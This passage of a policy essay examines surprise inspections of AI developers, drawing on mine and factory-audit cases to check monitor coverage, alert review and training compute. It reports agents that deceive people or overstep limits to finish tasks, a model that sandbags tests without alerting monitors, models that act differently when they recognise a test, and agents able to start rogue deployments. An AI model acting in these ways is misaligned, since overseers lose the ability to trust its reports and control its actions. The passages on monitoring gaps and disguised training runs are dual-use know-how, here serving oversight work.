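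The courts punished the cover-up more heavily than the law punishes giving advance warning of an inspection. Hughie Stover, the mine's head of security, told investigators that company policy forbade such warnings, although he had trained the guards to give them. He also tried to have thousands of pages of security records destroyed. A jury convicted him of lying and obstruction, and he was sentenced to three years in prison. Gary May, a superintendent, received 21 months for a conspiracy that included warning miners about inspections and concealing violations.

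Surprise alone would not have made the mine safe. Inspectors issued more than 500 citations and orders there in 2009 despite the tip-offs, and the mine kept operating. The inspectorate's own later review found that its staff had also overlooked serious hazards.

After the explosion, inspectors started to arrive on evenings and weekends and take control of a mine's phones. The penalty for a tip-off had not changed, but guards could no longer warn anyone that inspectors had arrived. When inspectors did this at another Massey mine in September 2010, they caught crews cutting deeper than the approved plan allowed, without proper ventilation.

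An AI developer's staff can warn each other much faster than miners could, because one message in a company chat channel reaches everybody at once. Inspectors can't take over the chat system of a company with thousands of employees, but they could limit how many people learn of the inspection. They could start by preventing the automatic message that visitor software in many offices sends to staff when a guest signs in.

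### From the front door to a working login

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at an AI developer with a legal right to enter. The receptionist doesn't know who they are and calls security, who call the legal department. The lawyers want to read the authorization and agree on what it covers. Security wants to check the inspectors' identities, backgrounds and ties to competitors before giving them access to a model. The IT department then has to issue laptops, and each system's owners have to approve access. If the inspectors want to see the chips, they also need permission from the company that runs the data centre, and they probably have to fly there.

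The table gives rough estimates of the delay at each step, since nobody has timed such a visit. The figures in the second column include nights.

| Step | Nothing arranged (estimate) | Arranged in advance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Reception | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Lawyers | 4 to 24 hours | 0 to 30 minutes |
| Vetting | 1 to 5 days | None on the day |
| Issued laptop | 2 to 8 hours | 5 to 15 minutes |
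| Account permissions | 4 to 48 hours | 5 to 30 minutes |
| **Total if each step waits for the last** | **About 1½ to 8½ days** | **15 to 90 minutes** |
| Remote data centre, if needed | A further 1 to 3 days | A further 3 to 12 hours, mostly travel |

The lawyers and the IT department can work while security does the vetting, which cuts the delay without preparation to between 28 hours and seven days. The only real case took much longer. Anthropic announced that METR's access had started 33 days after Amodei promised it, even though both sides wanted it and had worked together before. Much of that time presumably went on negotiating terms, which a law would settle beforehand.

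A delay of 28 hours or more gives a developer enough time to hide most reversible practices, so an unannounced inspection that begins with vetting is close to an announced one.

Advance arrangements could follow the nuclear rule. The inspectorate would give each developer a list of perhaps 20 possible inspectors, and the developer would vet them all once a year. Since any three of them could arrive on any day, the developer would learn very little from the list about when to expect an inspection. The developer and the inspectorate would also settle the legal terms in advance and name a few people to receive the inspectors. The inspectors' laptops would stay in a locked cabinet, and somebody would have to keep them updated, because a computer that has been off for six months can easily take an hour to install updates when it is turned on.

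Switching on an inspector's dormant account can alert the developer to an upcoming inspection, so it would be better to keep the accounts active and have inspectors log in every week or so, whether or not they plan a visit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag the traffic of evaluators who test live systems, to keep false alarms from disrupting work. That is sensible, but anyone who can see the tags can also see what the inspectors are doing, so very few people should have access to the tags.

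Even 15 minutes would be long enough for an engineer to switch on a monitor. Inspectors could therefore log in and save a copy of the current settings before they go to reception. If the developer won't allow that, they could start with the history of changes. If they arrived at 9:00 and the history showed that somebody switched on a monitor at 9:12, that would be a finding, provided that nobody could have edited the history in the meantime.

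METR's staff at Anthropic already have badges, laptops and accounts. If their agreement lets them decide what to examine and when, they could check monitoring unannounced on any working day, without any new law.

### The developer's case for delay

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets in. Somebody who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without the company's safeguards. An impostor with a convincing badge could also exploit a rule that staff must admit inspectors immediately. Evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but attackers would have more reason to target an evaluator that worked inside five developers.

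These are reasons to vet inspectors and to keep data on the company's own machines, but they don't justify waiting until the inspectors arrive to start the vetting. A receptionist could also identify inspectors more reliably from a list with photographs than from a letter.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because inspectors can't forget what they have seen, and a few of them may later work for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators can take away, and contractual cooling-off periods before they can work elsewhere. In the October assessment, METR saw the sensitive evidence before Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers progress faster. Anthropic could therefore protect its secrets at publication without keeping the evaluators out. The public got a less detailed report as a result,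 a real drawback that delaying the inspectors would not have avoided.

The FTC has given developers' lawyers a newer argument for settling terms with evaluators in advance. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency's investigation covers METR as well as the developers, and Stanciuc reports that it plans to send demands to other third-party AI organizations. Whatever an evaluator writes down could therefore end up with a regulator or, later, in a lawsuit. A developer might reasonably want to agree beforehand on how evaluators will respond to such demands, but it might also just want them to write less down.

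Privacy justifies restricting access to some material, because agent transcripts can contain customers' files and internal messages can contain employees' medical information. But inspectors don't need to read a transcript to see whether a monitor scored it. They could start with settings, dates and counts, and ask for contents only if something looked wrong.

Confidential legal advice may justify delaying access to individual documents. In EU competition inspections, if officials dispute a company's claim that a document is privileged, they can put the document in a sealed envelope until the dispute is settled. The Commission will also wait a short time for a company's lawyers to arrive, as long as nobody interferes with the evidence in the meantime.

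Companies have broken that condition. In 2008 the Commission fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million because somebody had broken the seal officials put on an office door overnight. In 2012 it fined the Czech energy group EPH €2.5 million for obstructing an inspection of its email. Officials had told the company to block several accounts, but somebody restored access to one of them, and the company diverted incoming messages away from others.

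An AI developer could offer a similar freeze while its lawyers read the paperwork. From the moment the inspectors arrived, it would stop changing monitors and agent permissions and stop deleting logs, except in emergencies, when two people would have to approve and record each exception. A freeze of an hour or two would disrupt very little, but one that lasted through five days of vetting would interfere with ordinary work, so the company has its own reason to do the vetting beforehand.

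## Inspecting models in use inside the company

Inspectors with a working login can look at what the developer's models are doing that day, but the company may have staged what they see. Factories provide the best-documented examples of such staging and of how it was later discovered.

### How factories stage compliance

At almost every worksite that Transparentem investigated in India and Myanmar, people said that managers hid young workers during audits or told them to stay away. The workers waited in dormitories, bathrooms, a warehouse, a pump room and a cellar. In India they waited from ten minutes to eight hours. At one mill there, staff locked workers under 18 in a room until the auditors had left. A young worker in Myanmar said her manager made her work nights because auditors came during the day.

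Some of these methods need more warning than others. One factory in Myanmar told day labourers not to come to work that week, so it presumably knew roughly when the auditors would arrive. Locking teenagers in a room takes a few minutes, so it can also work during a surprise visit, unless an auditor insists on opening the door.

Transparentem's investigators learned about the hiding by interviewing workers away from the factory, in their own languages and without their employers' knowledge. The workers often brought up audits themselves. Brands then ordered new audits of all the factories in Myanmar, which found nobody under 18. The factories may have stopped employing young workers or hidden them again. One company conceded that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. Several of the manufacturers denied deceiving auditors.

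People who work in auditing told Human Rights Watch that factories stage fire safety. One of them, with decades of experience, described consultants who clear blocked exits and unlock doors for the audit. He said these consultants were especially common in China but also worked in Bangladesh, India and Malaysia. A factory can stage safety equipment just as easily by handing out masks in the morning and collecting them in the evening, though an auditor might notice that all the masks are new.

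Sometimes a disaster exposes what the auditors missed. In 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits. The factory had received a certificate for its working conditions weeks earlier. It isn't clear whether managers had unlocked the exits for the auditors or the auditors had failed to check them.

A factory in Malaysia seems to have kept up a permanent display for auditors. Managers kept migrant workers' passports in lockers and gave the workers keys, but several workers told Transparentem that they couldn't freely enter the guarded room where the lockers stood. A few said the keys were meant to fool auditors. The manufacturer denied this, and a local organization hired by one of its buyers found no evidence of deception. An AI developer could have a similar arrangement if nobody read its monitors' alerts.

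Factories can also move work to a site the auditors don't know about. For a 2015 report on Cambodia, Human Rights Watch interviewed 270 garment workers from 73 factories. Team leaders at one of H&M's suppliers allegedly told workers to spend Sundays sewing H&M clothes at an unauthorized subcontractor, without overtime pay. An auditor who checked the main factory's timesheets would have seen a day off. Better Factories Cambodia, an International Labour Organization monitoring programme, apparently did not cover at least 14 of the 25 subcontractors that Human Rights Watch examined.

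In these cases, workers and industry insiders revealed the staging to outsiders, who had to find them and win their trust. Later audits did not expose it. Inspectors at an AI developer have another source, the transcripts that agents usually leave of their work, including work done at night and on Sundays.

### A checklist for internal deployments

The table sets out five questions about a developer's internal use of its models. Much of the evidence comes from lists that Charnock and colleagues compiled. The times are estimates that assume the responsible staff cooperate.

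| Question | Evidence to request | How fast the company could change it | Record the change would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models are running? | A live list from the serving system (the software that passes requests to models), with request counts for the past six months | Minutes to withdraw a model | Deployment history; a sudden drop in requests; error messages |
| Who uses them? | Access lists; usage by account and team | Minutes to remove access | Log of access changes; complaints from staff who lost a tool |
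| What may agents do? | Permission settings; the passwords and keys that agents hold; rules on which agents need a sandbox | Minutes for one agent, days for all of them | Permission history; a rise in failed tasks |
| What share of activity does a monitor examine? | Serving records matched with monitor scores; rules that decide which monitor reads what | Minutes to hours to switch on a monitor | History of settings; scores dated long after the activity |
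| Does anyone review the alerts? | The alert queue with dates; filters that discard alerts; the outcome of a sample | Minutes to close old alerts, days to read them | Many closures in a short time |

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, so a list of released models does not answer the first question. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has unusually strong hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If inspectors came on one random day each quarter, they would have a 41% to 46% chance of arriving during a given six-week period. They should therefore ask about every model that has answered an internal request since their last visit, including models known only by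 a codename.

If the company withdrew a model on the morning of the inspection, its request counts would drop suddenly, for example from thousands an hour to none at 9:10. The drop could have an innocent cause, such as a crash, but an engineer should be able to explain it and show the error.

Records of which accounts used a model help inspectors test claims about restricted access. Suppose a company says only its safety team may use a new model until testing is complete. If the team has 30 members and 400 accounts used the model last week, someone has broken the rule or the rule has changed. Inspectors should also look at accounts that belong to programs rather than people, since an agent can start other agents and a list of employees won't include them.

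An inspector checking agents' permissions can start with the company's written policy. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, while OpenAI requires isolation for any work that executes untrusted code, including code written by a model. The inspector can't learn from either policy what a particular agent can reach. She could pick 50 agents that ran last week and compare what each was allowed to do with what its task required. An agent fixing the company's website, for example, has no obvious need for access to model weights.

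An inspector should also compare the agents' permissions on the day of the visit with those from a week earlier, in case the company has just restricted them. Cutting access for thousands of agents at once would probably interrupt a lot of work, and the failed tasks would be hard to hide from the engineers waiting for the results.

Monitoring coverage needs the most careful definition. Developers don't publish the share of internal agent activity they monitor. Their monitors also vary in quality, so a company could truthfully report full coverage while using a weak monitor for its most dangerous work. Inspectors need to see the rules that assign activity to monitors, and to ask whether each monitor has access to the agent's reasoning or only its actions. In one METR experiment that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to reasoning raised the average share of bad behaviour that monitors caught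 from 52% to 80%.

Much of this monitoring happens after the model has acted. A second model reads the transcript, flags anything suspicious and passes it to a person, sometimes through further filters. An alert can be lost at any of these stages. Anthropic has said that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which a model summarizes flagged activity and people review it. It has also said that it sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they still let the right cases through.

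Inspectors could take 50 alerts from the past few months and record how long each one waited, who looked at it and what that person decided. They would learn less from planting a test alert, because staff who know inspectors are in the building will answer it quickly. If the company has tried to clear a backlog, the closing times should show it. For example, one account might have closed 600 alerts in an hour, an average of six seconds each.

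### What outside reviewers have achieved

Outsiders have already examined some of these things, but slowly and with the companies' help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR worked from internal documents, written answers, interviews with staff and a checklist of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm. Among other things, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors.

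METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime. An inspector on a one-day visit wouldn't have this kind of exchange with the developer. However, METR relied largely on what Anthropic told it, and it could not publish the answers to its checklist.

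METR visited Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 and found previously unknown gaps in the company's monitoring. At about the same time, it carried out a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies answered questionnaires about how they used and monitored AI internally, and let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it very hard to shut down.

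METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively looking for it. An inspector who asks which models are running could therefore, in principle, find agents that nobody at the company meant to start. But this conclusion applies to the models of early 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months.

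The same report found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. The public can't tell which company had the worst monitoring, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. METR also let companies withdraw silently at any time before approving the use of their information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without outsiders knowing. METR discloses these limits, and says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

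A company couldn't quietly withdraw from a surprise inspection with legal backing, but it would have less reason to help than in a voluntary review. METR's researcher needed three weeks to study part of one company's monitoring, and the four-company report came out about three months after the work began. In two days, two inspectors can establish whether a monitor was running and whether anyone read its alerts, but they probably can't find out how easily an agent could fool it.

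Inspectors would get more done in those days if they already knew where a company kept its serving records and monitor scores, because they could start matching them within the hour. They would have to update this knowledge often, as it may be wrong within six months. Charnock and colleagues warn that findings about monitoring go out of date quickly because developers keep changing their systems.

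### When the model does the staging

A model can produce a result similar to staged compliance, without anyone at the company intending or knowing it, if it recognizes a test and behaves better than it would in ordinary work. A surprise visit doesn't prevent this evaluation awareness, because the test itself may look artificial whether or not the visit was announced.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be under evaluation. They used this method to measure the rise in evaluation awareness during the training of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released o3 in 2025 and has since replaced it several times, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

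A bigger weakness of the method is that a model may notice a test without writing anything about it. METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but did not think the argument covered simple thoughts, such as noticing a test. If the measured rate falls from one model to the next, the newer model may recognize fewer tests or just mention them less often.

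Two newer results that Charnock and colleagues cite are more worrying, though neither measures evaluation awareness directly. OpenAI found that its Astra model can deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to, without alerting even monitors designed to catch this. The finding does not show that Astra does this unprompted. Anthropic studied a model called Hacker-Opus, which had learned to pursue rewards at the expense of its instructions. The company's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. It may have recognized the automated tests as tests, or they may have covered the wrong situations.

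Evaluation awareness could make misbehavior much harder to detect during an inspection. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its ordinary tasks, and inspectors give it 300 test tasks. If the model can't tell tests from ordinary work, the inspectors have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it recognizes 80% of the tests and never misbehaves in those, the chance falls to 45%.

Over its last 100,000 ordinary tasks, the same model would have misbehaved about 1,000 times. Inspectors can't read that many transcripts, but they can have another model grade them and read some of the ones it flags. If the grader catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 2,800 transcripts, about 800 of which are real cases. A person who read 50 of the flagged transcripts would find about 14 real cases, far more than the tests would produce.

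Charnock and colleagues describe a similar combination of automated grading and human reading. METR says in its Progress Report that it put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendency to misbehave or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on incidents that companies had reported and on cheating in its own difficult tasks. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Inspectors should therefore take extra transcripts from long and difficult tasks, because a purely random sample may contain few of them.

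Records of ordinary use can also mislead inspectors. A model may mistake real work for a test and behave as it would in one. It may also behave better when it expects a monitor to read its transcript. If the company picks the transcripts, it could leave out embarrassing ones, so the inspectors should draw the sample themselves from the serving system's full list.

Tests are still useful for situations that have not yet come up in ordinary work. Inspectors could make them harder for a model to recognize as tests by taking a real task that an agent did last month, along with its files, and changing one detail.

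### Checking a claim that every internal agent has a monitor

Suppose a developer's public safety report says that it monitors all its internal agents. Two inspectors arrive on a Tuesday and have working accounts by 9:15. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

Inspectors save a copy of the current monitor settings and the history of changes, then ask the company what its claim about monitoring agents means. "Agent" might exclude programs that call a model without a person present, and "monitor" might mean that a second model reads one session in ten. If the claim is true only under a definition no outsider would have guessed, that is itself worth reporting.

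Next they need a count of all agent sessions that doesn't come from the monitoring system, which can't count sessions that never reach it. The serving system has such a count because it handles every request. The inspectors match its records for the past six months with the monitor's scores:

| Source of the sessions | Sessions | With a monitor score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's coding tool | 1,700,000 | 1,699,000 | 99.9% |
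| Automated research | 240,000 | 228,000 | 95% |
| Tests of models' abilities | 50,000 | 12,000 | 24% |
| Accounts with no listed owner | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** | **1,940,000** | **97%** |

Three quarters of the test sessions have no score, even though the total looks respectable. This gap resembles the one at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The inspectors could easily have missed this gap if they had only read transcripts. A random sample of 200 sessions would contain about five test sessions and would have a 37% chance of including none from the ownerless accounts.

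A missing score doesn't prove that a session went unmonitored, so the inspectors pick 30 of the 38,000 test sessions without a score and ask an engineer to explain each one. Six turn out to be duplicates or runs that crashed before the agent did anything, and the other 24 had no monitor. That suggests about 30,000 unmonitored test sessions (95% confidence interval roughly 23,000 to 35,000), and the company's claim is false even at the low end of that range.

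The inspectors then look at coverage day by day. If it was 24% for six months and jumped to 100% at 9:20 on the morning of the inspection, somebody switched on a monitor after the inspectors arrived. With a month's notice, the company could have switched it on up to four weeks earlier, and inspectors who asked for only the last 30 days of records might have seen nothing wrong. The period they examine should therefore be much longer than any warning the company could have had.

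The company might also have run a monitor over its old transcripts to fill in the missing scores. This is reasonable after discovering a gap, and it could uncover past incidents. But the scores would have recent dates, and the inspectors should count those sessions separately, because running a monitor four months after a session can't stop what happened in it.

How serious the gap is depends on what the agents in the unmonitored tests could do. The company has mainly made a false statement if they ran in a sealed environment with no internet connection, but it has taken a serious risk if they were practising hacking with a route to the internet. Inspectors should be able to tell which happened by checking the permission records for those sessions and trying to load a web page from the test environment.

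Even with perfect coverage, the company could still miss harmful actions. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful actions in the sessions it reads, and staff review 60% of its alerts in time. With 97% coverage across all sessions, the chance that a person sees a harmful action in time is 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 47%. In the tests, it is 12%. The inspectors can check coverage and review times in a day or two. They would probably have to take the monitor's accuracy from the company's own figure or from a longer assessment.

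Inspectors could also miss agents that never use the serving system, such as when a researcher runs a copy of a model directly on research chips. Records of chip use might reveal those. Agents run by a contractor are even harder to find. The inspectors could ask which outside firms hold keys to the company's models and compare the answer with the keys that were active last month. But the contractor keeps its logs on its own systems, and by the time the inspectors have permission to read them, the contractor will know they are coming.

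## Checking training runs against the records

The two inspectors in the last example could trust the company's serving records. Factory auditors often can't trust the timecards and payrolls they see, because double bookkeeping is common. Inspectors checking what an AI developer has trained depend even more on records, since most of the training will have finished before they arrive.

### False timecards and payrolls

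BusinessWeek's *Secrets, Lies, And Sweatshops* (2006) describes how one Chinese factory got its false records. Ningbo Beifa made pens for Wal-Mart, which had caught it three times underpaying workers and breaking overtime rules. A fourth offence would have ended the relationship. Tang Yinghong, then an administrator there, says a consultant phoned and offered to get the factory through its next audit for $5,000. The consultant advised on making false records look authentic and coached the managers on what the auditors would ask. According to Tang, the factory passed without changing its practices. Beifa's lawyer confirmed that the company had hired the consultants but denied any dishonesty.

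Falsifying records takes a lot of work. To cover three months, a factory with 300 workers who each work 26 days a month must invent 23,400 daily entries and make the payroll match them. Software that produces two sets of reports, which Taylor mentioned as a way to evade audits, automates most of this work.

It is hard to say how common the practice is. One compliance manager at a large multinational, speaking anonymously, told BusinessWeek that the share of Chinese suppliers caught with false payroll records had risen from 46% to 75% in four years. The magazine also read summaries of 28 audits of Chinese factories, and at most of these factories auditors had found records that seemed designed to mislead them.

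Sarosh Kuruvilla and his colleagues at Cornell University have much better data, which they spent two years persuading companies to share. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that they examined 40,458 factory audits from 13 countries and found that about 45% relied on false or unreliable information. The figure was more than half in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits. That implies a rate below 30% in the other 11 countries. In *Seeing double?*, SLCP, which runs shared factory assessments, cites a similar figure from Kuruvilla's 2021 book of 41.1% for more than 15,000 clothing industry audits between 2011 and 2017.

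The "unreliable" category could include factories with disorganized paperwork rather than double books. But the unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, and disorganization alone wouldn't consistently make factories look better. The figure could also be too low, because audits based on undetected false books would have counted as reliable.

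Apple's figures for its electronics suppliers are far lower. Its *Supplier Responsibility 2018 Progress Report* (2018) lists 38 cases of falsified working hours in 756 assessments, or 5%. The Express Tribune's *Apple finds more supplier problems* puts the previous year's total at nine cases. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that seven of the nine most serious breaches at Apple's suppliers in 2020 concerned working hours or falsified labour data. Apple's *People and Environment in Our Supply Chain* (2026) lists only two cases of falsified hours for 2025, a year with 895 assessments, 216 of them unannounced.

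Suppliers may have become more honest, or better at falsification. Apple now collects weekly data on the hours of more than 1.4 million workers, which makes last-minute forgery harder but could also lead a determined cheat to keep false books all year. China Labor Watch's *CLW's Research Challenges the Reliability of Apple's 2016 Progress Report* used 1,261 pay stubs from a Pegatron factory in Shanghai and found worse compliance than Apple had reported. In September 2015, 43.7% of the workers exceeded Apple's limit of 60 hours a week, and in October 71.1% did. These figures cover one factory in two autumn months, so they are weak evidence about Apple's suppliers in general, but they do show the value of records that someone outside management has a copy of.

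### How auditors catch false books

The usual method is to cross-check timecards against records that other people keep for other reasons, which a manager who falsifies timecards may forget about. For example, a quality inspector initials a defect sheet so that someone can find the faulty machine, and a lorry driver gets a signature on a delivery note so that his firm gets paid. If a sewing worker's timecard shows she had Sunday off but her initials are on Sunday's defect sheet, one of the two documents is wrong.

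Auditors can also compare totals. Suppose a production line makes 100 jackets an hour, and its timecards show 26 eight-hour days in a month. It should have made 20,800 jackets that month. If delivery notes show that 29,000 left the factory, the extra 8,200 would have taken another 82 hours, or more than three hours of overtime a day. The factory might have shipped old stock or used a subcontractor, but then it should have stock records or an invoice from the subcontractor.

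Audits that BusinessWeek reviewed caught factories in a similar way. At Young Sun Lighting, a lamp maker in Dongguan, the time sheets and payroll showed no overtime. Other records that auditors found at the site and elsewhere showed three to five hours of overtime a day, and interviews with workers supported them. Young Sun denied breaking any rules. At a toy factory in Zhongshan, workers told auditors about a second set of records that listed the real overtime. Managers said a fire had destroyed some of the papers.

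Sedex (2017) told auditors to locate production, quality and time records while touring the site, and Sedex still requires them to compare what they learn from documents, interviews and observation. Some factories refuse to provide records. When one of Apple's suppliers withheld its production records in 2017, Apple treated the refusal as one of its most serious violations and required an independent review of all relevant records.

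Auditors who arrive unannounced also encounter false records. The Fair Labor Association, a coalition of clothing and sports brands, audited 88 factories in 18 countries without notice and found an average of 18 violations per factory. The association thought the true number was probably higher because factories often hid the original documents and showed auditors false ones. One factory in Guangzhou had written instructions for surprise audits, which included having the receptionist gather the relevant papers at once.

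### What a training run leaves behind

A large training run also creates records for people who have no interest in safety inspections. The table lists the main ones.

| Record | Why people keep it | Who controls it | What inspectors can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log, which shows the jobs each chip ran | To share chips among teams | The developer's engineers | Power use, cloud bills |
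| Cloud bill | To get paid | The cloud company | Number of chips in the scheduler log |
| Power data | To charge for electricity and prevent overloads | The utility and the data centre's operator | Which chips were supposedly idle |
| Checkpoints | To restart after a crash and compare versions | Researchers, often on rented storage | Training code, experiment logs |
| Experiment logs | To see whether a model is learning | Researchers, sometimes an outside software firm | Checkpoints, scheduler log |
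| Chip purchases | For payment, tax and warranty claims | The chip maker and the developer's finance staff | Serial numbers of the chips in the racks |

The cloud bill is the most independent of these records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for commercial purposes, so inspectors could use this data now. The data does not cover chips that the developer owns, and nobody adds it up across cloud companies. A bill can also mislead, because a developer that reserves 20,000 chips for a year may pay the same amount whether the chips train a model or sit idle.

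Suppose a developer used 5,000 chips for 58 days on a run that it wants to keep quiet. The scheduler log has to describe those chips somehow, and inspectors can test each possible description:

- If the log lists them as idle, their power use should have been low.
- If it lists them as broken, there should be repair tickets and warranty claims.
- If they were serving customers, the serving system should have enough requests to account for them.
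- If they were running research experiments, there should be experiment logs, and researchers who can explain what they learned.

Research is the hardest of these explanations to disprove because it is partly true. A secret training run uses power, writes checkpoints and produces logs just as an experiment does. Inspectors would have to notice that hundreds of supposedly separate experiments were together training one large model.

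Consistent falsification therefore seems harder at an AI developer than at a factory, where one manager may control the timecards, the payroll and most of the production records. A developer would need the cooperation of infrastructure engineers, researchers and finance staff, and perhaps of a cloud company with its own reputation to protect. But developers delete many records for ordinary reasons. A checkpoint of a very large model can exceed ten terabytes, so researchers routinely discard old ones. A missing checkpoint is weak evidence of concealment unless the company had promised to keep it.

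### Accounting for 108 million chip-hours

Inspectors can also check whether a developer's declared activities account for the computing it had available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three steps for doing this. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, somebody verifies the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

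Take a developer with 50,000 chips. Over 90 days they provide 50,000 × 90 × 24 = 108 million chip-hours. The developer declares the following uses (all figures invented):

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Initial training of a new model | 42 |
| Further training of the same model with rewards | 18 |
| Research experiments | 22 |
| Running models for customers and staff | 14 |
| Testing models | 4 |
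| **Declared total** | **100** |
| Not explained | 8 |
| **Available** | **108** |

To see how much training the unexplained 8 million chip-hours could supply, inspectors need the number of useful operations a chip performs per second. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a reasonable figure for training. The remainder is then worth

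8,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is enough to matter legally. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later training of the same model towards the total. The declared model took 60 million chip-hours, or 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU threshold and 14% below California's.

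Ansari finds that the EU rules and the since-revoked US reporting requirements both rely on the company's own figures, with no independent technical check. Inspectors could compare those figures with the result of a calculation like this one.

Most of the 8 million unaccounted-for chip-hours were probably lost for innocent reasons, such as broken chips, crashed jobs and machines sitting idle between teams. Records that accounted for every hour would be more suspicious than records with 7% missing.

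Power data can help show whether the unexplained chips were idle or training. Suppose a chip and its share of the server draw one kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle. Over the 90 days, the data centre would have used about 102 gigawatt-hours if the unexplained chips were all idle, and 108 if they were all training. Inspectors could use this 5% difference only if they could predict very accurately how much electricity the declared uses should have taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of prediction among the open research problems.

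Checking the records rack by rack is easier. If the scheduler log lists a rack as idle for three weeks but its meter shows full power throughout, inspectors can see the contradiction without modeling anything. In this example, inspectors confirm that 6.5 million of the missing chip-hours belonged to idle or broken chips. The other 1.5 million could supply about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, too few for a training run above the EU threshold.

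A surprise visit helps a little here, because inspectors can compare the live list of jobs with current power readings before anyone can stop or relabel a job. Older readings should still be available even with a month's notice, if the data centre keeps them.

### Small runs and convenient labels

Inspectors who rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations could still miss a smaller one that is dangerous. The table shows how much of the developer's computing a run of each size would take.

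| Operations in the run | Chip-hours | Share of the 108 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 64% |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 6.4% |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 0.64% |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 0.064% |

A developer could hardly hide a run of 10²⁶ operations in this data centre. A run of 10²⁴ would need only 1,000 of the 50,000 chips for four weeks, and the developer could pass those chips off as normal breakdowns. Such a run wouldn't produce a leading model from scratch, but a developer that already has one could use the run to improve the model's hacking skills or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Baker and colleagues study only uses of thousands of chips over several months, so even the measures they propose might not catch a run this small.

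Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Newer chips also make it worse because they do the same computing in fewer chip-hours. If the hidden run used chips twice as fast as the inspectors had assumed, the original remainder of 8 million chip-hours would amount to 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The declared uses may also be wrong. The 22 million chip-hours declared as research could contain a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost three times what the 8 million unexplained chip-hours could supply. An inspector should therefore spend more time on the largest research jobs than on the unexplained chip-hours. She could list every research job that used more than, say, 100,000 chip-hours. There can be at most 220 of these, few enough to ask about individually. A developer could have split a long run into shorter jobs, so she should also add up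 the chip-hours of jobs that started from each other's checkpoints.

Software can help distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power and network use. On 20,000 jobs, a 5% error rate would mean about 1,000 mistakes. Nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work when a company tries to disguise its jobs. Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical restriction for chips that only run finished models. They suggest putting these chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still send text to users but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could then largely disregard the 14 million chip-hours of customer and staff use. The restriction would be less effective against training with rewards, in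 which much of the work is generating answers.

### Repeating part of a run

A developer could also overstate how much computing a genuine run needed. Inspectors can test this by repeating a small part of the run. They load a randomly chosen checkpoint and continue training with the declared code and data until they reach the next one. If their result closely matches the saved checkpoint, the developer has probably described that stretch of training truthfully. The match won't be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

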